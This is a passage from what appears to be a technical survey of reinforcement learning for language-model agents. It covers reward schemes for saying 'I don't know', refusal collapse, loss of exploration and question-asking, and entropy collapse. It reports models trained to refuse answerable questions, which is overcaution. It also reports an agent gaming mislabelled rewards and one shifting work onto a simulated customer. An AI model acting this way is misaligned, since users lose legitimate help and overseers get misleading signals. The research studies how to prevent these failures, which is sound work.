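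| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture restored refusals in the three larger models, but the smallest refused most unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of the mixture. Accuracy fell more on AMC 2023, a school competition, than on MATH-500, but AMC 2023 has only 40 questions. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% reduced accuracy more clearly, with Qwen2.5-7B's average across the answerable tests falling from about 55% to 45%.

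Refusals also spread beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", rose from 9% to 99%. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but they didn't test it on comparable factual questions that have answers. A model that had merely become reluctant to answer factual questions would get the same result.

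Their reward also gives the model a reason to say "I don't know" when it suspects that the problem is broken, but not when it only doubts its own solution. If a problem has an answer but the model can't find it, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with the same remedy for search agents. Agents trained from scratch refused 6% of ordinary test questions when 10% of their training questions were unanswerable, and 52% when 30% were. When agents had first learned from 5,000 search examples, refusals stayed below 2% even with 30% unanswerable training questions. The share of unanswerable questions is therefore an unreliable way to control how often an agent abstains.

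### The confidence at which answering pays

A designer can instead reward abstention on every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $k$, and abstaining earns $a$. Answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p-k(1-p)>a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{a+k}{1+k}.$$

*TruthRL* (2025) uses rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. Here $k=1$ and $a=0$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above one half.

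| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stated target of 75%, as a penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Stated target of 75%, as a reward | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With a belief of 0.6, the export agent should answer under the first three schemes and abstain under the last two. Kalai and colleagues call the last two strategically equivalent, which is true if the agent can only answer or abstain. They can lead to different behavior if the agent can also run a test. Suppose the test would leave the agent confident enough to answer whatever the result, and right 90% of the time. Its expected score would rise from 0 to 0.6 under the penalty scheme, but only from 0.75 to 0.9 under the reward scheme. If running the test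 deducts 0.2 points, the agent runs it under the penalty scheme but says "I don't know" without running it under the reward scheme. To keep the two schemes equivalent, the designer would have to cut the deduction under the reward scheme to a quarter of that, or 0.05 points.

### Six wrong answers and two abstentions

The threshold describes what an ideal agent would do if it knew its chances of being right. A model in training learns from comparisons between its own responses, which can lead it to behave differently.

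*TruthRL* explains its third reward level with an example group of two responses, an abstention and a false answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives both the same reward, so neither has an advantage and training can't favour honesty. When a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1, the abstention scores higher than the false answer. The method can also discourage abstention. In groups with both an abstention and a right answer, abstentions became rarer as training went on.

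The difficulty arises with hard questions. Suppose a model gives eight responses to one question, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0-(-0.75)}{0.433}\approx +1.73$$

and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. These numbers don't depend on the size of the rewards. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, or if it lost nothing and abstaining earned only 0.05, dividing by the spread would give the same +1.73. This helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues' search agent refused 99.9% of questions for a reward of 0.05.

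The advantage also does not reflect what the model could have learned. Suppose it currently gets the question right one time in ten but could, with practice, get it right nine times in ten. Six attempts will all fail about 53% of the time. When they do, training pushes the model towards abstention as strongly as if nobody could answer the question. Later groups then contain fewer attempts, so a success is less likely. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question.

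Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, without a search engine. Early in training, most of the groups from which a model could learn about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. The Llama model soon abstained on every question when trained with *TruthRL*'s rewards and the smallest of three batch sizes.

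Their remedy bases the reward on the group of responses to each question. If any response is right, they assume the model can answer the question and give −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. If none is right, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first stage of training, they apply this rule to half of the questions and right-or-wrong grading to the other half, where a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions doesn't train the model toward either answering or abstaining. In the second stage, they apply the rule to every question.

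The rule replaces the fixed threshold of one half with one that depends on the group. An abstention is rewarded only if every attempt in the group fails, so when $n$ of the other responses are attempts, abstaining has a higher expected reward than attempting if $(1-p)^n$ is greater than $p$. If the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts, the threshold is about 20%. If only one is an attempt, the threshold rises to 50%, so frequent abstention still tends to encourage more abstention.

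| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56% |
| Llama, *TruthRL* rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |
| Qwen, no training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 34% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | 37% |
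| Qwen, *TruthRL* rewards | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 70% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 52% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that their method, KARL, improves on the untrained models in both accuracy and errors. Compared with right-or-wrong training, KARL lowered the Llama model's error rate by 27 points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by almost 14 points. An owner who can easily check answers might prefer the model trained with right-or-wrong grading, even though it guesses.

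### A model that falls silent on questions it can answer

Che and colleagues show that a model can stop answering even without dividing by the group's spread. They study a model that first chooses whether to answer and, if so, what to say. Training adjusts an internal score that determines the probability $P$ of answering. A small change in that score changes $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that rarely answers is therefore very slow to learn to answer again.

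Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should push a model that has stopped answering to start again. Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty contains the same factor $P(1-P)$. This factor shrinks to zero as the model stops answering, so the reward and the penalty both lose their effect.

The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model can choose to abstain during training, and different questions share parameters, so that learning not to answer hard ones also suppresses answers to easy ones. A model with separate parameters for each question would learn roughly the right threshold. During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ units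 of training.

Dividing by the group's spread also introduces an error. When only one of a group's eight responses gives an answer and the rest say "I don't know", that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever $p$ is above one half. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, so the model learns to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, when it should abstain. *TruthRL*'s penalty is 1, so its intended threshold is already one half and the error doesn't change it.

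Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. They measured the result on 500 questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so it was the training signal from the hard questions that had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

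A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by the tenth step. The model began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps, so the collapse isn't always permanent, but many training runs would end long before then.

Che and colleagues' solution is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a threshold turns low-confidence answers into "I don't know" only when the model is in use. The reward adds a Brier score to a correctness term, as in Damani and colleagues' RLCR. RLCR gives correctness a weight of 1, but Che and colleagues recommend a higher weight, because at exactly 1 a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to improve. With a weight of 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about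 80%. The larger model reached 94% accuracy and was confident enough to answer 98% of questions.

These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs. Che and colleagues tested one family of models on a mix of questions they built to meet their conditions. The models chose between answering and refusing with a single designated first word, so the experiments don't cover refusals in free text. The confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so the repair still needs testing with confidence that the model states in words.

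### Rewards that vary with the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for an easy question as for an impossible one. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustment based on the attempts in each group. It starts from *TruthRL*'s rewards, calculates the usual advantages, and then adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that were right. The adjustment is zero when half the attempts succeed, −1 when all do, and +1 when none does.

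They make the adjustment after dividing by the spread because changing the reward would also change the advantages of right and wrong answers. A version that changed the reward lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. The adjustment discourages needless abstention on easy questions. But in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises each abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues say causes the trap.

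Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and evaluated them on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 question sets. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. With Llama, the method beat *TruthRL*'s rewards on 17 of the 31 sets. On six representative sets, it beat them on four with each model, by at most about two points, but with Qwen it trailed them by almost six points on another. Each result comes from a single short training run. On one set, Llama's accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with 0.3 of the full adjustment, 56% with half of it and 55% with all of it. This looks more like chance variation between runs than an effect of the adjustment.

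Zhang and colleagues instead estimate each question's difficulty before training the agent to abstain. If an ordinary search agent answers a question correctly with probability $p$, refusing it earns a basic reward of $1-p^{\gamma}$. The "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make refusing less attractive. With $\gamma=0.2$, refusing earns about 0.10 on a question that the agent gets right 60% of the time and 0.37 on one that it gets right 10% of the time. Refusing and answering earn the same on average when the success rate is about 25%, compared with 50% when $\gamma$ is 1. The method, AWA-RL, also lowers the reward for refusing when the agent refuses more questions in a batch than these estimates predict, and raises it when the agent refuses fewer. An agent that refuses everything therefore earns less for each refusal, which gives it a reason to start answering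 again.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions and tested it on three question sets that require combining facts. The agents in this table had first learned from search examples.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Varying, with $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

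The varying reward did better than the fixed one on both measures and prevented the near-total refusal that a fixed reward had caused in agents trained from scratch. With $\gamma=0.2$, those agents refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly, compared with 49.3% correct when refusing earned nothing. The method needs extra computation to estimate the difficulty of every training question, and it has not been tried on larger models or on tasks such as repairing software.

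### Never abstaining and always abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, produced both extremes by varying the reward for "I don't know". They gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on multiple-choice medical questions. The formula above gives the threshold in the second column.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
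|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose above its average accuracy, where answering everything becomes worse than abstaining. Qwen's accuracy stayed above every threshold in the table, and it never collapsed. These results fit Che and colleagues' first condition, though each test had only about 100 questions.

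On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. It said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses before training, so about one group of eight in 400 would contain an abstention. Training therefore had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. Gao and colleagues found the same effect when they used only right-or-wrong grading in their first stage. Abstentions disappeared, and rewarding them in the second stage didn't bring them back.

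A model that always abstains or never abstains is hard to change because training can only compare responses that the model produces. A model that never abstains can still become more accurate, as Granite did on the mathematics problems, going from 46% to 66%, but a model that always abstains also stops learning to answer. Showing a model examples before reinforcement learning can help with both problems. Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples with 30% of the answers randomly replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, but its accuracy was only 35%.

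A model that refuses only some questions isn't necessarily refusing the ones it is unsure about. If it refused at random, it would lose right and wrong answers in proportion to how often it gives each. Zhang and colleagues' search agent refused 18 points more questions, which would have lowered its accuracy by about 10 points if the refusals were random. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so it mostly refused questions that it would have got wrong. Gao and colleagues' Llama model was less selective. With KARL, it gave about 14 points fewer right answers than the model that always guessed, compared with about 23 points fewer if the refusals had been random.

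Forcing the model to answer the questions it refused tests more directly whether it refused out of doubt. When forced to answer, Che and colleagues' silent model got nearly all of its easy questions right, so its silence on them did not come from doubt.

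## How reinforcement learning trains exploration and questions away

Training can teach an agent to stop gathering evidence, much as it can teach a model that learns to abstain to stop answering. This can happen even when any agent able to use the evidence would get more reward by gathering it. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that the agent interprets its test results correctly. An agent early in training often can't, which changes the behaviour that training reinforces.

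### How a beginner learns to avoid the test

In the earlier ten-turn version of the export bug, a skilled agent earned 8.1 points by testing first and 6 by never testing. A beginner might misread the test result so often that only 62% of its later answers are right. Testing would then earn it an expected 9 × 0.62 = 5.58 points, less than the 6 it would get by never testing. Testing raises its expected score only once more than two-thirds of its later answers are right.

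Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how training can turn this temporary weakness into a permanent one:

1. At the start of training, the agent can't reliably use what it learns.
2. Informative actions therefore lower its total score, because they give up immediate points and bring in too few later ones.
3. Training makes those actions rarer.
4. The agent then gets no practice in using information, so informative actions never become worthwhile.

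The loop starts only if gathering evidence means giving up immediate reward and helps only when the agent then uses the evidence reliably. If the export agent could test and answer in the same turn, even the beginner would average 6.18 points by testing, slightly more than the 6 it gets without testing.

### A safe arm that teaches nothing

Norman and Clune tested this explanation in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many related environments and must adapt to each new one by remembering its earlier attempts there. The usual methods, of which RL² was one of the first, train a single policy to maximise the total reward over all attempts.

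Their simplest task is a slot machine with ten arms, which researchers call a bandit. The first arm always pays 0.5, so pulling it teaches the agent nothing. Each of the other arms has its own average payment, drawn anew for each machine from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and individual pulls vary around that average. On a typical machine, the best of these nine arms pays about 1.5 per pull on average, so an agent with 100 pulls should spend some of them looking for it.

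The table gives the average total over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling and UCB-1 are standard algorithms that people designed for bandits.

| Method | First arm pays 0.5 | First arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB-1 | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

When the first arm gave a reward of 0, RL² explored much as the specialised algorithms did and scored about as well. Raising that arm's reward to 0.5 cut RL²'s score by more than half, even though more reward was available. In four of the five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50 points. In the fifth, it earned about 80.

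The best evidence for the loop is the difference between RL²'s two columns. Poor settings are unlikely to explain that difference, because Norman and Clune tuned RL²'s settings separately for each version of the task. First-Explore differs from RL² in its network, training method and reward, so we can't tell which of these caused its higher score.

The safe arm works like a reward for an interim answer that uses up the turn. With 100 turns, exploring first is clearly the better policy. RL² failed because it never found that policy, not because the reward favoured a different one.

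### Treasure rooms and mazes

In a second task, the agent moves blindly around a grid of 81 squares that hides eight objects, each worth between −4 and 2 points. It has ten episodes of nine steps in the same room. A third of the objects have positive values, which average 1, while the average over all objects is −1. If the agent finds an object and returns to it $n$ times only when its value is positive, it expects

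$$-1+\frac{n}{3}$$

points from that object. Exploring therefore pays only if the agent can return more than three times. After a first episode of exploring it has nine chances, so it must use what it found more than a third of the time.

RL² and a later method, VariBAD, learned to stay almost still and scored 0.2, while First-Explore scored 2.0. When every object was worth between 0 and 2, so that exploring was rewarded immediately, RL² scored 7.2, VariBAD 9.6 and First-Explore 11.1. First-Explore's lead in this easier version suggests that the loop doesn't explain all of its advantage.

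Adding a bonus for exploration did not solve the problem. HyperX, another existing method, rewards visits to new places at first and gradually withdraws that reward. As the bonus faded, the agent learned to stay still and scored −0.2. Training it ten times as long produced the same result. Even when Norman and Clune made the penalties milder, so that slightly more than one return made exploring worthwhile, the three existing methods scored below 1, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore.

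The third task is a maze with three visible goals. Each has a 30% chance of being a treasure worth 1 point and is otherwise a trap that deducts 1. Trying an unknown goal loses 0.4 points on average, but in the first of four episodes, the chance to return to a treasure three times adds an average of 0.9. The best possible policy averages at most 0.64 points, and First-Explore reached 0.47. In all five of their runs, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and earned exactly 0.

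### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

First-Explore trains two policies, an explore policy and an exploit policy that learns to score as highly as possible using whatever the explore policy has found. Training reinforces an exploratory episode if the exploit policy then beats its previous best. The explore policy's own score doesn't count, so it isn't penalized for giving up immediate points. A weak exploit policy means fewer successes to learn from, but it no longer makes exploring look harmful.

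After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploratory episodes on new environments and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. The agent explores for that many episodes and exploits for the rest. On the bandit, its average reward per pull stays near zero at first and jumps close to the maximum after about ten pulls.

One limit of the method is that the explore policy learns only to help the next exploit episode, so it may miss a plan that needs several explorations. Norman and Clune compare this to someone who has four days to survey a plain, starting from the centre each morning. A spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as a walk through one quarter of the plain, but it forces the walker to retrace ground on later days.

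The explore policy also ignores penalties, which could be dangerous outside a simulation. A robot cook might try a recipe that damages the kitchen, even if its designer had penalized such damage. Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the explorer's training. They don't claim that the method trains efficiently. Their networks also had only a few layers, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a large language model.

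### When only the final outcome counts

Developers often reward language-model agents only for the final outcome. Asking a question then carries no immediate penalty, but training can still fail to teach an agent to ask. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains this failure by separating two skills. *Action selection* is choosing questions and tool calls that bring in useful evidence, and *belief tracking* is revising beliefs correctly when that evidence arrives.

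An agent that is weak at either gathering evidence or using it is harder to train in the other skill. Suppose the export agent runs its test but answers "yes" whatever the result. It is right in 60 cases out of 100 with or without the test, so an outcome reward does not make testing more common. If the agent rarely tests, it has few results from which to learn how to revise its answer. Exploring lowered the score on the bandit. Here it leaves the score unchanged, which is still enough to stop the agent from improving. Zou and colleagues call this problem "information self-locking".

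During reinforcement learning on two tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned higher rewards, but its questions didn't become more informative and sometimes became less so. In one task, the agent infers a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items. In the other, MediQ, it questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a medical question.

Zou and colleagues then kept the agent's questions fixed and had a stronger model or hand-written rules update its beliefs. The link between informative questions and high rewards became much stronger. The questions had therefore been more useful than the agent's own rewards indicated.

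#### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

Another test replaced all of the patient's replies with "Unknown" to check whether they mattered to the agent. Belief consistency in the table measures how closely the agent keeps to its initial judgement.

| Agent | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Belief consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 78.7 |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 92.8 |

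After training, the agent did better with no information from the patient than the untrained agent did with real replies. Training improved its answers based on the initial description by 25 points, while the replies' contribution fell from 10.75 points to 5.5.

Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a better first guess leaves fewer errors for the replies to correct. Without replies, the untrained agent was wrong 69.5% of the time. Real replies removed about 15% of those errors, compared with about 12% for the trained agent. By this measure, training reduced the agent's use of evidence only slightly. But it also made the agent stick more to its first judgement, even though the agent was still wrong in 39% of cases.

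#### Why the two skills improve slowly together

Zou and colleagues also derive a limit on how quickly an agent can escape. Let $I$ be the amount that an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, measured by the rise in its belief in the right answer. Let $C$ be the total of all the upward steps in the agent's own belief in the right answer. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the largest possible improvements are roughly

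$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the problem. If the agent makes no use of evidence, $C$ is zero and outcome rewards can't improve its questions. If both skills are weak, both improve slowly. The result depends on several technical assumptions, and it implies a long delay, not that escape is impossible.

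Removing rewards for early answers is not enough to make an agent seek evidence. The agent no longer loses points by looking, but it must still learn during training that looking helps.

### Giving credit to informative steps

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, keeps the outcome reward but changes how training distributes credit among the steps of an attempt. A question gets a positive label if the reply contains new information and a negative one if it doesn't, as when the patient can't answer. A belief update gets a positive label if the agent's stated confidence in the right answer rises and a negative one if it falls. Labeling belief updates requires the right answer, which is usually available in training.

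If an attempt has $P$ positive steps and $N$ negative ones, AREW adds $\lambda/P$ to the advantage of each positive step and subtracts $\lambda/N$ from that of each negative one, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. With one useful question and three useless ones, the useful question gains $\lambda$ and each of the others loses $\lambda/3$. These adjustments always sum to zero, so an agent can't increase their total by asking more questions. If all the steps have the same label, AREW changes nothing.

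The table gives test scores for the Qwen model. All versions used PPO, a common training method in which a second network estimates how well each attempt is going. FloDial is a set of troubleshooting conversations.

| Task | Outcome reward alone | Labels for questions | Labels for questions and belief updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
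| MediQ | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

The MediQ score for outcome reward alone is lower than the 61% in the test with "Unknown" replies, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. AREW improved the score in all 28 comparisons, which covered seven tasks, two models and both versions of the method, though in one case the gain was only 0.4 points.

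The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. When Zou and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels on the three-attribute task, the score was 40.0 with 10% reversed but 65.0 with 20% reversed. With half reversed, the labels contain no information and the theory predicts no benefit on average, yet the score was 30.3, compared with 18.3 for outcome reward alone. Chance differences between training runs could explain both results. If so, the smaller gains in the table may also be due to chance.

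#### The same labels as interim rewards

A designer could instead add the labels to the reward as points. On the three-attribute task, this raised the score from 18.3 to 73.7, almost as much as AREW did. Interim rewards can therefore help an agent escape self-locking if they reward useful evidence instead of early answers. ΔBelief-RL takes this approach by rewarding increases in the agent's belief in the right answer.

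Direct rewards were more sensitive to bad labels than AREW. With 20% of labels reversed, the agent trained with direct rewards scored 32.3, compared with 65.0 under AREW. In another test, Zou and colleagues made 30% of the negative labels positive. The agent with direct rewards ended up with about six times as much positively labelled text as negatively labelled text, while the ratio under AREW was 1.6. It also scored lower, at 23.3 compared with 30.7. It had learned to collect positive labels that had little to do with solving the task.

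#### Letting the customer do the work

Zou and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which both the agent and a simulated telecom customer can act. With outcome reward alone, the agent increasingly told the customer to make repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some problems and earned early rewards, but the agent still struggled with cases that needed its own tools. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 with outcome reward alone and 0.50 with AREW.

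Labels are harder to obtain in this setting. In a version of the benchmark without a customer, AREW's positive labels came from the benchmark's evaluator, which can detect when the agent has taken one of the expected actions. A developer whose agent repairs unfamiliar software would usually have no list of expected actions.

### Good questions that get the blame for a bad ending

An agent may also ask a good question early, lose track of the problem and then waste the rest of the episode. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, use the term "belief deviation" for the gap between what the agent believes and the true state of the problem. They assume that the further an agent's beliefs are from the truth, the larger the errors it makes in updating them. Past a certain point, more questions bring no progress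 on average.

Zou and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which a man watches someone who looks exactly like him being executed for a murder that the watching man committed. The agent asks whether the executed man was his identical twin and learns that he was. It then asks the same thing in other words. If the attempt fails, training may lower the advantage of the first question along with that of the useless ones after it. This becomes more likely as the useless ending gets longer relative to the useful beginning. The team found that the advantages of early text did drift downwards in failed attempts on two tasks.

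The T3 method ends a training attempt early when the agent stops making progress. In a number-guessing game, T3 ends the attempt when a guess contradicts earlier clues. In the puzzles, it does so after five questions in a row get the reply "unknown". When the agent must identify hidden logic circuits from a list, it does so after three turns that eliminate no candidates.

The gains from T3 varied widely. With PPO, it raised accuracy on the circuits from 61.7% to 77.8%. With GRPO, it raised accuracy on the number game from 61.3% to 91.4%, but on the puzzles by at most three points. The 3-billion-parameter model that Zou and colleagues tried gained little, possibly because it lost track too early for its attempts to contain much useful evidence.

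Accuracy on the circuit task rose slightly, to 69.0%, when each step had a 10% chance of ending the attempt, which supports the idea that long endings do harm. With a 50% chance, accuracy fell to 13.2% because most attempts ended before the agent could learn anything. A designer therefore has to remove useless questions from training without removing the useful ones.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

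Researchers who train models on mathematics and programming describe another loss of exploration. They measure it with *policy entropy*, the model's average uncertainty about its next token,

$$\mathcal{H}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big],$$

where $\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the probability of the next token given the text so far. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06.

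Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, rewarding answers that a program could check. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. Of 2,400 training steps, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance. Without any measure to preserve entropy, performance $R$ closely followed the curve

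$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model and set of training data. At zero entropy the curve reaches a ceiling of $b-a$, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the model exchanges uncertainty for reward until it has none left.

Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces tokens that are already likely. Training raises the probability of tokens with a high advantage, which lowers entropy if the token is already likely and raises it if the token is rare, because probability then spreads more evenly. The first case dominates because good models tend to be confident when they are right. Cui and colleagues' two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict how training updates the tokens that contribute most to the fall. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the method, KL-Cov raised average scores from 38.6 to 40.6 with a 7-billion-parameter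 model and from 45.8 to 52.2 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

#### What researchers dispute

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can improve without losing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that applied whenever the model's entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of the model trained without the bonus. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' curve, which describes training without such measures, but it means the ceiling isn't a fixed property of the model.

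Jin and colleagues also question entropy as a guide to performance. During training on mathematics, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.89 on a programming test, 0.05 on one mathematics competition and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) concludes that higher overall entropy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better training. The usual average mixes successful attempts with failed ones and reasoning with formatting, so it can hide the changes that matter.

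The cause is also in dispute. Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and found that entropy falls faster when each batch is reused for more updates or the training problems are less varied. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) instead describes updates that lower entropy as consistently outweighing those that raise it, and rescales both. *STARE* (2026) adjusts the advantages of selected tokens to keep entropy near a target, and reports gains of 4% to 8% over rival methods on two mathematics competitions. These explanations overlap, and several may be true.

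Researchers also debate how training affects the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that training may make some correct solutions harder to reach, even as it raises accuracy on a single attempt.

Entropy collapse may also make doubt harder to detect. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Rewarding low entropy made this overconfidence worse, and rewarding high entropy reduced it.

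### Varied wording is not evidence

Entropy collapse and a failure to gather evidence are different problems. Cui and colleagues' models worked on problems that contained all the necessary information, so they had nothing to look up. Their attempts became less varied, whereas an agent that stops asking questions misses information within a single attempt.

Randomness and exploration can occur separately. After training, First-Explore always takes the action with the highest probability, so its choices have no randomness, yet it explores systematically. A language model with high entropy might phrase its guess about the export bug in a hundred different ways without opening the log. Raising its entropy would vary the phrasing more but might not lead it to gather any evidence.

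Training can still connect the two problems. If an agent asks a question in only one attempt out of a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a question. In this situation, called exploration collapse, training has almost nothing to reinforce, as with the models that never abstained.

An agent can nearly stop using a tool during training even as its accuracy improves. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about images and can call a tool to locate objects in them. Within 80 training steps, the share of attempts with a tool call fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. The paper suggests that training favours direct answers because they involve fewer steps. The tool may still have been useful, because an agent that had learned to use it well might have been even more accurate.

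Some collapses have more mechanical causes. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that training can over-reinforce the control tokens that structure tool calls, which breaks the calls. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised examples made training more stable. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces collapse to "transition-blind" credit assignment, in experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

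Frequent tool use does not prove that an agent is learning from evidence, either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop querying a source after judging that it returns nothing useful. Designers might penalise tool calls in response, but a heavy penalty can restart the loop that Norman and Clune describe. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of each question so that agents can still explore the hard ones.

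## What an answer already given does to the evidence that follows

Suppose the export agent patches the date code before the owner explains what is wrong. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so the premature patch may influence how the agent uses the owner's explanation. This can happen even if nobody scores the first patch, so removing every reward for early answers wouldn't prevent it.

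### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

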